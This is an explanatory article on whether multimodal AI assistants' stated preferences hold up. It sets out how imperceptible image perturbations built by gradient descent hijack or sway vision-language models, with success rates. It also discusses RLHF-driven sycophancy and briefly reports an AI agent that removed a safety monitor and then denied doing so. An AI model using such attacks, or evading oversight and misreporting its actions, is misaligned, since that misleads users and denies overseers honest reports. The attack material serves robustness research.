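# Can the stated preferences of multimodal AI assistants be trusted?

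## How a multimodal assistant comes to express a preference, and why an image can change it

Multimodal assistants are AI systems that take in pictures and sound as well as text and reply in ordinary language. People ask them for judgements as well as facts. A user might upload a photograph of a mountain lake and ask whether the place is worth visiting, and the assistant might answer that it looks quiet, beautiful and worth a trip. The assistant computes this answer from the photograph and the question, rather than repeating an opinion its developers wrote about the lake, so a change to either input can change the answer.

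Researchers use "preference" here to mean a model's tendency to favour one answer, option or outcome over another. Its stated preference is the one it gives when asked. Neither term implies that the system has feelings. The tendency matters because people act on the answers, and because someone who wants a particular answer may have altered the image. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*, describe a possible attack in which someone makes faint changes to a landscape picture and uploads it, the picture reaches social media or a travel site, and a user who asks an assistant about the destination gets a bad review of it.

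### From pixels to an answer

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for the brightness of its red, green and blue. A language model instead processes a sequence of vectors (long lists of numbers), one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Most multimodal models therefore have an image encoder, which turns the picture into vectors that the language model can process alongside the words.

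Meta's technical report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) gives the sizes at each step for an open model small enough to run on a home computer. The encoder cuts a picture of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. Each patch's vector also depends on the other patches, so a strip of blue between mountains can get different vectors from the same strip between bathroom tiles. The model then merges every block of four neighbouring patches, which leaves 256 image tokens, and a small adapter network converts each into a list of 6,656 numbers, the same length that the model uses for a word. The model therefore processes 256 vectors for the picture of the lake alongside the dozen or so for the question.

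Models process images in different ways. Google's Gemma 3 starts with 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Some newer models have no separate encoder. In Gemma 4 12B Unified, which *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) uses as a template, the raw pixels of each patch go through little more than one layer of arithmetic before they reach the language model. These differences matter little here, because in every case the pixels become vectors that influence the answer.

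An image encoder learns from captions. The one in *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report on a very large scientific model, was trained on about 300 million pictures paired with text. Training pulls the vector for each picture towards the vector for its own caption and away from the vectors for other pictures' captions. Web captions tend to describe lakes more favourably than car parks, so some of the assistant's valuation of images presumably originates at this early stage.

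The language model then produces the answer one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability (Muse Glimmer has 202,048 of them), the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the input. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

P(reply | picture, question) = P(token 1 | picture, question) × P(token 2 | token 1, picture, question) × …

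"The model favours a visit" then means that replies recommending the lake have a higher total probability than replies advising against it. Every factor in the product also depends on the picture, so anyone who can alter the picture can influence each of those probabilities.

### What training on human comparisons does to the answer

After its first training, on huge amounts of web text, a model can continue a glowing travel article or a scathing one. Developers then narrow this range by training the model on sample answers and then using human comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same question.

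*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) sets out the standard mathematics of this step (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the scores are equal, raters split evenly, and if A leads by one point, 73% of them choose A. Developers then adjust the assistant to earn high scores without changing it too much. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where β is how strongly the training favours high scores.

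Suppose the model was equally likely to give an enthusiastic and a cautious reply about the lake, and 73% of raters preferred the enthusiastic one. The trained model is then enthusiastic 73% of the time with β = 1 and 95% of the time with β = 3. With β = 3, training has turned a moderate preference among raters into a nearly fixed habit that no rater asked for.

Shapira and colleagues study this effect for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Agreement increases when agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones, but barely changes when the original model almost never gave the agreeing answer. In their experiments, the reward often favoured agreement in this way, and this shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tested.

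So the user preferences that go into training are not the same as the tendencies the model learns, and the difference has shown up in products. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and endorse their anger and doubts. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Users in a small trial before launch had liked the new version, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release.

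A preference can also emerge from training without reflecting popular taste. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing use of goblin metaphors by the company's models to a reward for one optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, that reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers without. The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, but during training, mentions of these creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate with the personality off.

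Some leanings form during pretraining, before people rate any of the model's answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Those built on Llama put relatively more weight on words of achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma put more on words of affection and belonging. One developer had trained a reward model on each family with the same human comparisons. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version "Love". Muse Glimmer has another source of inherited leanings, because it learned much of what it knows by imitating the output probabilities of a larger Meta model, Muse Spark. Its developers filtered out examples that revealed the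 teacher's name, but it would be far harder to write a filter for the teacher's opinions.

A change in what a model favours also does not show whom the change serves. Researchers on OpenAI's alignment blog give the example of a model that learns its grader rewards a certain way of writing code and starts writing that way. The model may be pursuing the grader's approval, or it may have inferred that users want such code too. Even a perfectly faithful model would have to follow some particular person's preferences, and those vary from person to person. A hiker and a parent with a pushchair, for example, want different things from a lake. OpenAI concedes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality cannot match the preferences of 500 million weekly users.

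### Why a picture is easier to tamper with than a sentence

An attacker who wants to influence the answer through text has to replace whole tokens, and the user can read the result. In an image, the attacker can change a pixel's brightness from 140 to 141 and nobody will notice.

Fine steps matter because they let the attacker use calculus. The model computes the probability of a reply from the pixel values almost entirely through smooth arithmetic. For each of the 602,112 numbers in a 448 by 448 colour picture, a computer can therefore calculate how much a slight increase would raise or lower the probability of a chosen reply. Together, these results are called the gradient. Developers use the same calculation to adjust the model during training, while the attacker leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the picture.

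The change to the picture is called the perturbation, and the perturbation budget is the most that any single value may change, written as a fraction of the 255 brightness steps. For example, if a pixel of the lake has red 90, green 140 and blue 200, a budget of 8/255 allows red to end up anywhere from 82 to 98, green from 132 to 148 and blue from 192 to 208. Each value moves by at most 3.1% of the full range. Under a budget of 1/255, each value can change by at most one step.

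The usual procedure, projected gradient descent, is a loop. The computer calculates the gradient, moves every value a small step in the direction that favours the chosen reply, and pulls back any value that has overshot the budget. With steps of two levels, the blue value above might go to 202, 204, 206 and 208, and there it would stay however many more rounds pushed it upwards. ("Descent" refers to the quantity the loop drives down, which is a measure of how far the model still is from giving the reply.)

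In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across many values. For example, a simple scoring rule might scale the 602,112 values to run from 0 to 1, multiply each by a weight of plus or minus 0.001, and sum the results. If every value moves by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 19. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.02. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. A one-step version of the attack based on this principle fooled a wide range of image classifiers.

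An attacker can alter sound in the same way as an image. A recording is a series of loudness readings, thousands per second, and each can be changed by an amount that no listener would hear. In models that accept many kinds of input, such as the one in *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), every kind reaches the language model as ordinary input vectors, so the attacker can use the same calculation.

### From misread photographs to hijacked assistants

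The phenomenon is older than chatbots. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make every image classifier they studied mislabel a picture it had recognised correctly, using a change too faint to see. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. They called such inputs adversarial examples, and theorists still study them, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). An altered picture can only make a classifier give a wrong label, but once language models were given image encoders, it could influence whole paragraphs of text.

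In one experiment in *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) optimised a picture so that LLaVA, an open model of the time, would reply with a fixed sentence inviting the user to download something from a malicious address, whatever the user had asked. They counted only exact matches. The attack never worked at a budget of 2/255, but it worked 94% of the time at 4/255 and 99% of the time at 8/255. The best available text attack, which could add a string of 32 nonsense tokens to the question, worked 13.5% of the time. This is decent evidence that the model was easier to attack through pictures than through text, although it compares the attacks of 2023, and better text attacks may have narrowed the gap since.

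Bailey and colleagues also trained an image to have the same effect as a written instruction to treat the Eiffel Tower as having moved to Rome. With no limit on the pixel changes, the model's answers fitted the false story on 85% of 20 test questions, and it named the Tiber as the river beside the tower. This attack needed much larger pixel changes than the fixed sentence did. Its success rate was 40% when changes were limited to 32/255, 10% at 16/255 and zero at 4/255.

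Neither technique suits an attacker who wants the model to give a lake a bad review. A fixed sentence looks absurd as a reply to most questions. For example, the images in *Attention Hijacking* (2026), a later work in this line, make a model give the same curt refusal to unrelated questions. Hidden instructions, as Lan and colleagues point out, work only as well as the model follows instructions. Their own attack instead optimises the image so that the reply stays on topic and favours the attacker's view.

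An image can also be altered to change what the model takes it to show, without changing the model's preferences. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, adjusted photographs until each image token in Qwen3-VL, a more recent open model, resembled the token at the same position in a different photograph. They counted a replacement as successful only if the model named the new subject, confirmed that it was there and denied that the old one was. This happened in 38.2% of cases at a budget of 4/255 and in 72% at 16/255. When they optimised for a particular reply instead, success on the same test stayed around 24% however large the budget was, largely because the effect weakened when the question changed. Even a successful replacement could keep part of the original scene. Asked about an altered picture of a dog on sunlit steps, the model described a tabby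 cat lying on those steps. A model with unchanged preferences would similarly give a lake a poor review if the lake's tokens resembled those of a rubbish tip.

### What the attacker has to know, and who supplies the picture

All these results assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients through them. Attackers can get this access to an open model such as Muse Glimmer, whose parameters Meta published under a licence that lets anyone download them. Outsiders normally have only black-box access to a commercial assistant such as ChatGPT, meaning that they can only send inputs and read the replies.

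Attackers who lack a model's parameters can make the perturbation on a model they do have and hope it transfers. In early work, Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made for one digit-reading network caused error rates of 2% to 87% on others. Bailey and colleagues made pictures to get LLaVA to output a fixed sentence, but these failed completely on another model, BLIP-2, and pictures made for BLIP-2 failed on LLaVA. A picture optimised on two models at once worked on both (99.8% and 80.6%) but scored zero on a third. It did move the third model somewhat closer to the target sentence, so Bailey and colleagues suggested that optimising on more models might succeed.

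Attackers should benefit when models share parts. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) argues that a picture crafted against a known open model can work against any system with the same image encoder. Such sharing is common. Gemma 3 and two versions of its sister model T5Gemma 2, for example, all use one encoder design of about 417 million parameters. However, a shared design helps an attacker less than shared parameters do. The encoder in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) copies the depth, patch size and overall size of the one in Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, but some versions of it are trained from scratch. An attacker who had studied Kimi K3 could only hope that the attack would transfer to those versions. Transfer attacks also tend to require larger changes to the picture. Zhang and colleagues note that most use perturbation budgets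 of 8/255 to 16/255, and that their own lower figures don't include the extra change needed for transfer or whatever is needed to survive the compression and resizing that pictures undergo online.

How much this matters to a user depends on where the picture came from. If the user took the photograph of the lake and uploaded it straight from the camera, no outsider had a chance to alter it. Often, though, the user found the picture on a booking site, where the hotel supplied it, or the assistant fetched it while searching for the user. Sellers choose their own product photographs and benefit when their products compare well. A stranger can repost a travel picture with changes that viewers will not notice.

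Some of these people control the whole image and others only part of it. An advertiser, for example, may own one rectangle on a page that the assistant reads as a screenshot. Bailey and colleagues also tested changing only a square within the image. A square covering 7% of the image made the assistant produce their fixed sentence 95% of the time when the square was always in the same place, but when its position varied, it had to cover about half the image to get a similar result.

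None of these suppliers knows what the user will ask, so the attacker optimises one picture against many questions at once. Bailey and colleagues drew their questions from a set of 52,000 ordinary instructions, then tested on 1,000 that they had not used in the optimisation. The questions are easier to predict for a travel picture, because most people who show one to an assistant ask some version of the same few.

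## What it means for a stated preference to be trustworthy

Suppose a user finds photographs of two lakes on a booking site and asks an assistant which one to visit for a swim. The assistant recommends Lake A. How far the user should rely on this recommendation depends on what would have changed it. A relevant fact, such as a pollution warning at Lake A, should change it, but a faint pattern in one of the photographs should not. If such a pattern could change it, a hotel owner at Lake B who supplied the photographs could add one to get Lake B recommended, and the user would have little reason to trust the answer.

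Turning this into something testable takes some care, because researchers use the word "preference" in at least three ways.

### Tendencies, rankings and wants

In its loosest sense, a preference is any tendency to produce one kind of answer. Lan and colleagues use the word this way for a model's opinions, its apparent personality and its tendency to make things up. This definition suits their experiments, which only require one kind of reply to become more likely than its opposite, though it sounds odd to say that a model "prefers" to describe objects that are not in the picture.

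Other researchers use "preference" to mean a ranking inferred from a model's choices. They have the model choose between many pairs of options, then look for one ranking that fits the results. Sometimes none does. A model might pick the lake over the museum, the museum over the market, and the market over the lake, in which case it has a clear tendency on each question but no overall ranking. When a ranking does fit, researchers can also estimate how strongly the model favours each option and work out exchange rates, such as one day at the lake for two at the museum.

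"Preference" can also mean something the model itself wants, either an aim it would pursue without being asked or an outcome that matters to it. Replies are poor evidence of this. In one of Lan and colleagues' examples, the user asks whether owning gold bars is appealing. With the original picture, the model replies that it is an AI assistant and has no personal preferences. With the altered picture, it replies that buying precious metals does appeal to it. The altered picture clearly changed the model's tendency. But since training can produce either reply, it would be strange to conclude that the model now wants gold, or that it first denied having preferences because it looked inward and found none.

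Different claims about a model rely on different senses of "preference". To report that an altered picture made an assistant recommend Lake B, a researcher only has to show that the assistant's tendency changed. The claim that a model values lives in one country twice as much as lives in another requires a ranking in which the strength of each preference is stable. Claims that a model would resist retraining, or that people owe it consideration, require the model to have wants. Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, acknowledges that it does not know whether Claude has "some kind of consciousness or moral status", according to Fortune (2026). A swimmer deciding whether to trust the Lake B recommendation can leave that question open, because the recommendation can be reliable or unreliable whether or not the assistant is conscious or has moral status.

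### What the user needs from the answer

One requirement is consistency across contexts. An assistant that favours Lake A in a chat should not favour Lake B when it writes the same user's itinerary, unless the itinerary gives it a reason to.

The assistant's stated preferences should also match what it does. It might say that water quality matters most but then, when the user lets it make the booking, choose whichever lake the site lists first. Models do sometimes misreport their own behavior. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a recent case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which one of the company's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The agent misreported an action rather than a preference, but a user who trusts a stated preference relies on the same kind of self-description.

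Finally, the answer has to resist manipulation, meaning that it holds when somebody is trying to change it. This is a separate requirement because an assistant could pass every everyday check of consistency and act exactly as it says it would, yet still change its answer when shown a single image optimised to make it do so.

An assistant can meet all three requirements without giving good advice. For example, it could recommend the most expensive hotel every time, book it every time and never give in to an attacker. But its users could learn its habit and allow for it, as people do with a friend who only likes expensive restaurants.

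### How far the answer may move

A simple formula covers consistency and resistance to manipulation together. Let x stand for everything the model receives (pictures, question, earlier conversation) and p(x) for the probability that it chooses A over B. Let T be a stated set of changes that carry no information relevant to the choice, and write t(x) for the input after one such change. The requirement is then:

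|p(t(x)) − p(x)| ≤ ε for every change t in T

Here ε (epsilon) is the largest change in probability that the tester will tolerate. If the assistant picks Lake A 80% of the time and ε is 0.05, that figure must stay between 75% and 85% however the set changes. A similar condition applies to agreement between what the assistant says and what it does: the probability that it chooses A when a user asks for its opinion should be within ε of the probability that it chooses A when it does the booking.

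The words "for every" matter because a small average movement can include a very large one. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 changes, of which 999 leave the figure at 80% and one drops it to 5%. The average movement is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the worst is 75 points. If the changes arise by accident, the average is the fairer description, since a user would meet the bad one about once in a thousand times. The worst case matters more when someone can choose the change, because a hotel owner at Lake B who has found the bad one will use it every time.

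Random testing can miss such a change completely. In the simple scoring rule described earlier, random changes shifted the score by about 0.02, and coordinated changes of the same size shifted it by about 19. If that score is A's lead over B, the σ function that reward models use turns a lead of about 1.39 into an 80% probability that A is preferred. A typical random change moves that probability to 79.6% or 80.4%, while a coordinated one can move it to practically zero. A tester who tried only random changes would conclude that the model is very steady. Real networks are harder to attack than a plain sum, but a low average shift under random changes still tells us little about how far an attack could move the preference. Worst-case figures are usually provisional for the same reason, because they give only the largest shift anyone has found so far.

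The flip rate, the share of trials in which the choice reverses, can also mislead because it doesn't measure how far the model's preference moved. A fall from 51% to 49% in the probability of choosing an option reverses the model's more likely choice, while a fall from 95% to 55% does not, even though it is twenty times as large.

Under this formula, a model that answers "Lake A" whatever it is shown has a movement of zero and passes perfectly. The tester therefore also has to check that the answer changes when it should, for instance when the photograph shows a sign forbidding swimming. The result can't be interpreted without the list of changes in T. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier tests of model preferences for mostly reordering the options, rewording the question or changing the formatting. A model can give the same answer through all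 of those changes and still give a different one when the question is part of a real task.

### Which changes may move the answer

New facts belong outside T. If the user adds that the road to Lake A has flooded, the assistant should change its recommendation. New purposes, such as bringing a toddler, and requests to play a role also belong outside T. A user who asks for a grumpy travel critic's verdict wants a different answer and knows why it is different. T includes changes to the order of the two photographs, small changes in wording, invisible pixel patterns, and a hotel owner's note in the picture telling the assistant what to recommend.

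A workable test is whether the user would accept the change as a reason for a different answer if they learned of it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) includes a similar test in its definition of a successful attack, which requires that the reply serve the attacker's aim and that an observer of the exchange notice nothing wrong. The attacks work on people because users assume that the model sees the same picture they do.

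A hotel photographer who waits for golden evening light also shifts the assistant's answer, but the user can see the light and discount it. The assistant's memories of the user are harder to discount, because the user may not know which ones influenced the reply. OpenAI added rules for this to the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and preferences it has inferred must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. For example, one past request for places suitable for a toddler is a weak reason to rule out Lake A this Saturday.

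It is hardest to say whether a preference should stay the same when the task changes, as when a user asks for a Reddit post about the two lakes instead of a news article. Trhlik and colleagues distinguish this from role play, where a shift is expected, because a writing task does not tell the model to be somebody else. Similarly, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's default, users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a wish merely from what it thinks they want to hear. By that standard, the Reddit post can be ruder than the article but should still recommend the same lake.

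### Four places where the answer can go wrong

An unwelcome change can happen in different ways, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the assistant gives Lake A three points for clear water and two for quiet, then subtracts one for a stony beach and one for an ugly car park, for a total of three. Lake B scores two, so the assistant recommends Lake A. The hotel owner at Lake B then supplies an altered photograph of Lake A.

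| What changes | How the model treats Lake A | Lake A | Lake B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Clear water +3, quiet +2, stones −1, car park −1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| What it perceives | Green scum −3 in place of clear water | −3 | 2 | B |
| What it attends to | Clear water drops out of the sum | 0 | 2 | B |
| How it values what it sees | Quiet counts −1, as dullness | 0 | 2 | B |
| Whose instructions it follows | Sum unchanged, but it obeys the picture's supplier | 3 | 2 | B |

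If the model perceives scum, its values are intact and recommending Lake B is sensible. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues study attacks of this kind. In one of their examples, an assistant recommends a watch based on a picture it misperceives. They point out that the model stays helpful and honest about what it wrongly perceives, so safety training has nothing to correct. They also work out that even an attacker with total control over the model's perception could only get replies that would be honest for some picture. The attacker could get a bad review of a lake, since bad lakes exist. But if a user asks an assistant with access to current news who died today, no picture will make "Elon Musk" an honest reply while Musk is alive. An attacker who can also choose the question can easily get round this limit. In their example, the user sees a headline about a billionaire's death, the model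 perceives a photograph of Musk, and the question is "Who is this?"

When a model's attention is altered (in the everyday sense, not the neural network component), every sentence of its reply may still be true, so the change is hard to catch by checking facts. The model would confirm that the water is clear if the user asked, but it leaves the water out of the comparison and writes about the car park instead.

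When only the valuation changes, the model describes the same things with the same emphasis but judges them differently. It still reports that the shore is quiet, but now treats the quiet as a drawback. This is closest to what people ordinarily mean by a changed preference.

When the picture works as an instruction, the model's assessment of the lakes doesn't matter. The instruction may be readable text in the photograph or a pixel pattern with the same effect. Developers address this directly, at least in principle. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) ranks instructions by source: the company's fixed rules first, then its system-level rules, then developers, then users, and then defaults that context can override. Images, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-ranked source grants it. A user can grant it by photographing a recipe and asking the assistant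 to follow the steps, but nobody has granted it to the hotel owner. However, this rule only covers instructions. The model still has to use the photograph as evidence about the lake, so attacks on perception, attention or valuation are still possible.

Asking the model to describe the picture can help show which of these has happened, since an accurate description with an odd verdict suggests that the model perceived the picture correctly. But the altered picture may influence the description as well, and real cases are messier than the table. In another of Lan and colleagues' examples, a user asks about the balance of topping and crust on a slice of pizza. With the original picture, the model describes vegetables on one side and cheese on the other, and approves. With the altered picture, it finds the balance unsatisfactory, which looks like a change of valuation, but it also describes a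 filling of "meaty stew". The reply alone doesn't show whether the model misperceived the pizza and judged it accordingly, or whether the push towards a bad review led it to invent a reason.

### Is there a stable preference to protect?

The formula assumes that a model has some preference that could hold still. Not everyone agrees.

Mazeika and colleagues, whose work Trhlik and colleagues summarise, argue that large models develop coherent value systems. They report that one set of utilities (numbers for how much a model favours each outcome) accounts well for a model's choices between many pairs of outcomes, that the fit improves as models grow, and that it holds when the questions are translated or reworded. This is good evidence that the answers aren't just unrelated habits picked up from the web, since there would be little reason for such habits to become more consistent with scale.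 Coherent values would also make safety work easier, because a tester could measure them once and predict behaviour elsewhere.

Trhlik and colleagues argue that models' preferences exist only relative to a context. Models learn from sources with very different values, from Reddit to newspapers. They read the research as showing that later training mostly changes the style of the answers and leaves much of that mixture in place, and that different contexts activate different parts of what the model has learned. On this view, a question asked without context is just another context, so the answer doesn't reveal the model's "real" values. In their tests, changing the surrounding task affected choices far more than rewording did, although models still ranked very different outcomes in broadly the same order.

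Part of this dispute is about what belongs in T. If the task is irrelevant to the choice, a model that changes its answer between tasks is inconsistent. But if the task is a fair reason for a different answer, the model has one preference per task, and each could be steady. Such a preference is good enough for the swimmer, provided somebody tested it in the setting where the swimmer uses it. Trhlik and colleagues convincingly rule out treating a result from one setting as assurance about another.

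Another view is that models play characters. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model may say that it has thought of one, but if the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. The character talks as if it had chosen an object, but the model never committed to one. A model that names a favourite lake could likewise have no settled preference. Developers work partly in these terms. Anthropic's *Alignment* page, for example, includes the "ideal persona" for Claude in its description of the team's job.

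The character view explains the gold bars well. The denial sounds like an AI assistant, and the reply to the altered picture sounds like a moderately cautious investor. Perhaps the altered picture made the model answer as a different character, rather than giving the assistant a preference for gold. But this view can explain almost any result, because consistent choices can be attributed to one character and inconsistent choices to several. For someone deciding whether to rely on the answer, a character that always appears and can't be displaced would be as good as a value system.

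### People are easy to sway too

Psychologists had a similar argument about human beings. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people considered pairs of bets, one with a very likely small win and the other with a less likely large one. Many chose the bet with the likely win but put a higher price on the other, although both answers should have reflected the same preference. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic explained that people often work out a preference only when someone asks, and that the type of question affects how they do it. A question about price, for instance, draws attention to the sums of money.

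So inconsistency alone does not show that models lack preferences in any sense that people have them. A model's defenders could also object that travellers are swayed by golden-hour photographs and boxed menu items, yet nobody concludes that human recommendations are worthless. Small pixel changes can even influence people slightly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of a picture and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. People picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two brightness steps. But being swayed in a choice between two nearly identical pictures is a much smaller error than mistaking clear water for scum.

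The better reply to the objection is that an assistant can be manipulated on a larger scale than people can. A hotel owner who wants ten thousand travel agents to favour Lake B has to persuade them one by one, and some will refuse or warn the others. Ten thousand conversations with one assistant run on copies of the same model, so a picture that works in one is likely to work in many of the rest. A travel agent would also become suspicious after many failed attempts. With an assistant, as Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues note, an attacker can test altered pictures through a developer interface or a private account and release only the one that works.

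Copying also helps defenders. A developer who finds a weakness can repair it for everyone at once, and a tester can put the same question to a thousand fresh copies, which nobody can do with a person. The copies also won't all respond alike, because users phrase their questions differently and replies are partly random. Still, the argument justifies holding an assistant to a stricter worst-case standard than a travel agent, even if its average advice is just as good.

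### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec has five headline values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old and finds the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. However, the new version lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk. The October 2025 version mentioned it only as one way a model might end up with the wrong goal.

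Under the new text, a model serves the user badly if it seeks immediate approval, but also if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI wants GPT to raise considerations the user may have missed and leave the decision to the user. According to KIberblick, users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalisation, and the model should answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. If models managed this, the swimmer could ask whether an old conversation about toddlers had ruled out Lake A. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

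OpenAI would rather its models had few large wants of their own. It writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. Anthropic takes a different approach in *Claude's constitution* (2026). Askell and Carlsmith, its two main writers, present the document as a description of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. *Claude's constitution* generally favours cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules, and defines good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation" together with practical wisdom. It keeps firm commitments for certain cases, including those where their absence would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. The Decoder also quotes Anthropic as caring about Claude's "psychological security" and sense of self, partly because these may affect its integrity, judgment and safety.

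OpenAI relies more on ranking instructions by who gave them, and Anthropic more on values that hold up under pressure. The ranking should help when the hotel owner hides a command in the photograph. Well-rooted values might also help when the picture leads the model to treat quiet as dullness, though this hasn't been tested. Neither helps much when the model mistakenly sees green scum on clear water, because even a faithful assistant with excellent values would then send the swimmer to Lake B.

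## Surveys of model choices when nobody is attacking

An assistant can recommend Lake A in one conversation and Lake B in the next even when nobody has altered the photographs. Its replies are partly random and depend on the wording of the question, the order of the options and the task. A tester has to know how large these ordinary changes are before blaming an altered picture for a changed recommendation. Researchers measure them by giving a model thousands of choices. The surveys below describe the options in words, so they test how an assistant handles language rather than pictures.

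### Turning answers into utilities

Most of these surveys use forced choice. A researcher describes two options, labels them A and B, asks which one the model prefers, and tells it to reply with a single letter. The researcher repeats the question because replies vary, and presents the options in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

Suppose a model picks Lake A nine times out of ten when it is listed first and five times out of ten when it is listed second, which is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Averaging over the two orders cancels the advantage of being listed first, but also hides it. A model that always picks the first option would pick Lake A ten times out of ten in one order and never in the other. Its 50% average would make it look undecided, even though it follows a rigid rule. A user normally sees the lakes in only one order, so the booking site's layout would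 determine this model's recommendation.

The researcher then looks for one set of utilities that accounts for all the choices. The usual tool is the Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the value of each option varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and spread s, and that the model picks whichever option is worth more at that moment. The chance of choosing A is then:

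P(A over B) = Φ( (μA − μB) / √(sA² + sB²) )

Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If Lake A has a mean of 1.0 and Lake B a mean of 0.6, each with a spread of 0.5, the difference in means is 0.4 and the combined spread is √0.5, or about 0.71. Dividing the difference by the combined spread gives 0.57, and Φ(0.57) is about 71%.

If a museum has a mean of 0.2 and the same spread, the formula gives Lake B a 71% chance of being chosen over it and Lake A an 87% chance. The researcher can check the second figure by asking the model to choose between Lake A and the museum. If the model usually picked the museum, no means and spreads could reproduce all three pairwise results, because the formula always gives the option with the higher mean a chance above 50%. A good fit is therefore evidence that the model's answers come from a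 single ranking.

The formula uses only differences between means, so adding 5 to every mean would not change the result. The scale therefore has no natural zero, which makes it hard to justify claims that a model values one thing twice as much as another.

### Coherence that grows with scale

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 23 models, 18 open and five proprietary. Its 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, working as a fry cook at McDonald's, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. These outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly, so a program chose the next questions. It focused on pairs whose estimated utilities were close and on outcomes it had seldom compared.

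Larger models made choices that fitted a set of utilities better, were more decisive and contradicted each other less. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the earlier one of lake, museum and market, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. A simple calculation on a model's internal activity could recover much of the same ranking.

Some of this carried over to questions that didn't list options. When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is impressive if there were many paintings to choose from, but the ranking still failed to predict many of the answers.

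To test whether the utilities depended on phrasing, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed capitalization, punctuation and spacing, added typing errors, reworded the question and replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the question after long software engineering logs. In GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the utilities correlated strongly across these versions, while randomly generated rankings did not. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, left the mean utilities almost unchanged, with correlations above 0.99. GPT-4o's estimates were somewhat more sensitive to how many times each question was asked.

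These checks are good evidence that the utilities are not an accident of formatting, but weaker evidence about close decisions. If the outcomes include both a kayak and an asteroid, the correlation will be high as long as the model ranks the asteroid near the bottom, even if many neighbouring outcomes swap places. The software logs were also unrelated to the choices, so a model could ignore them.

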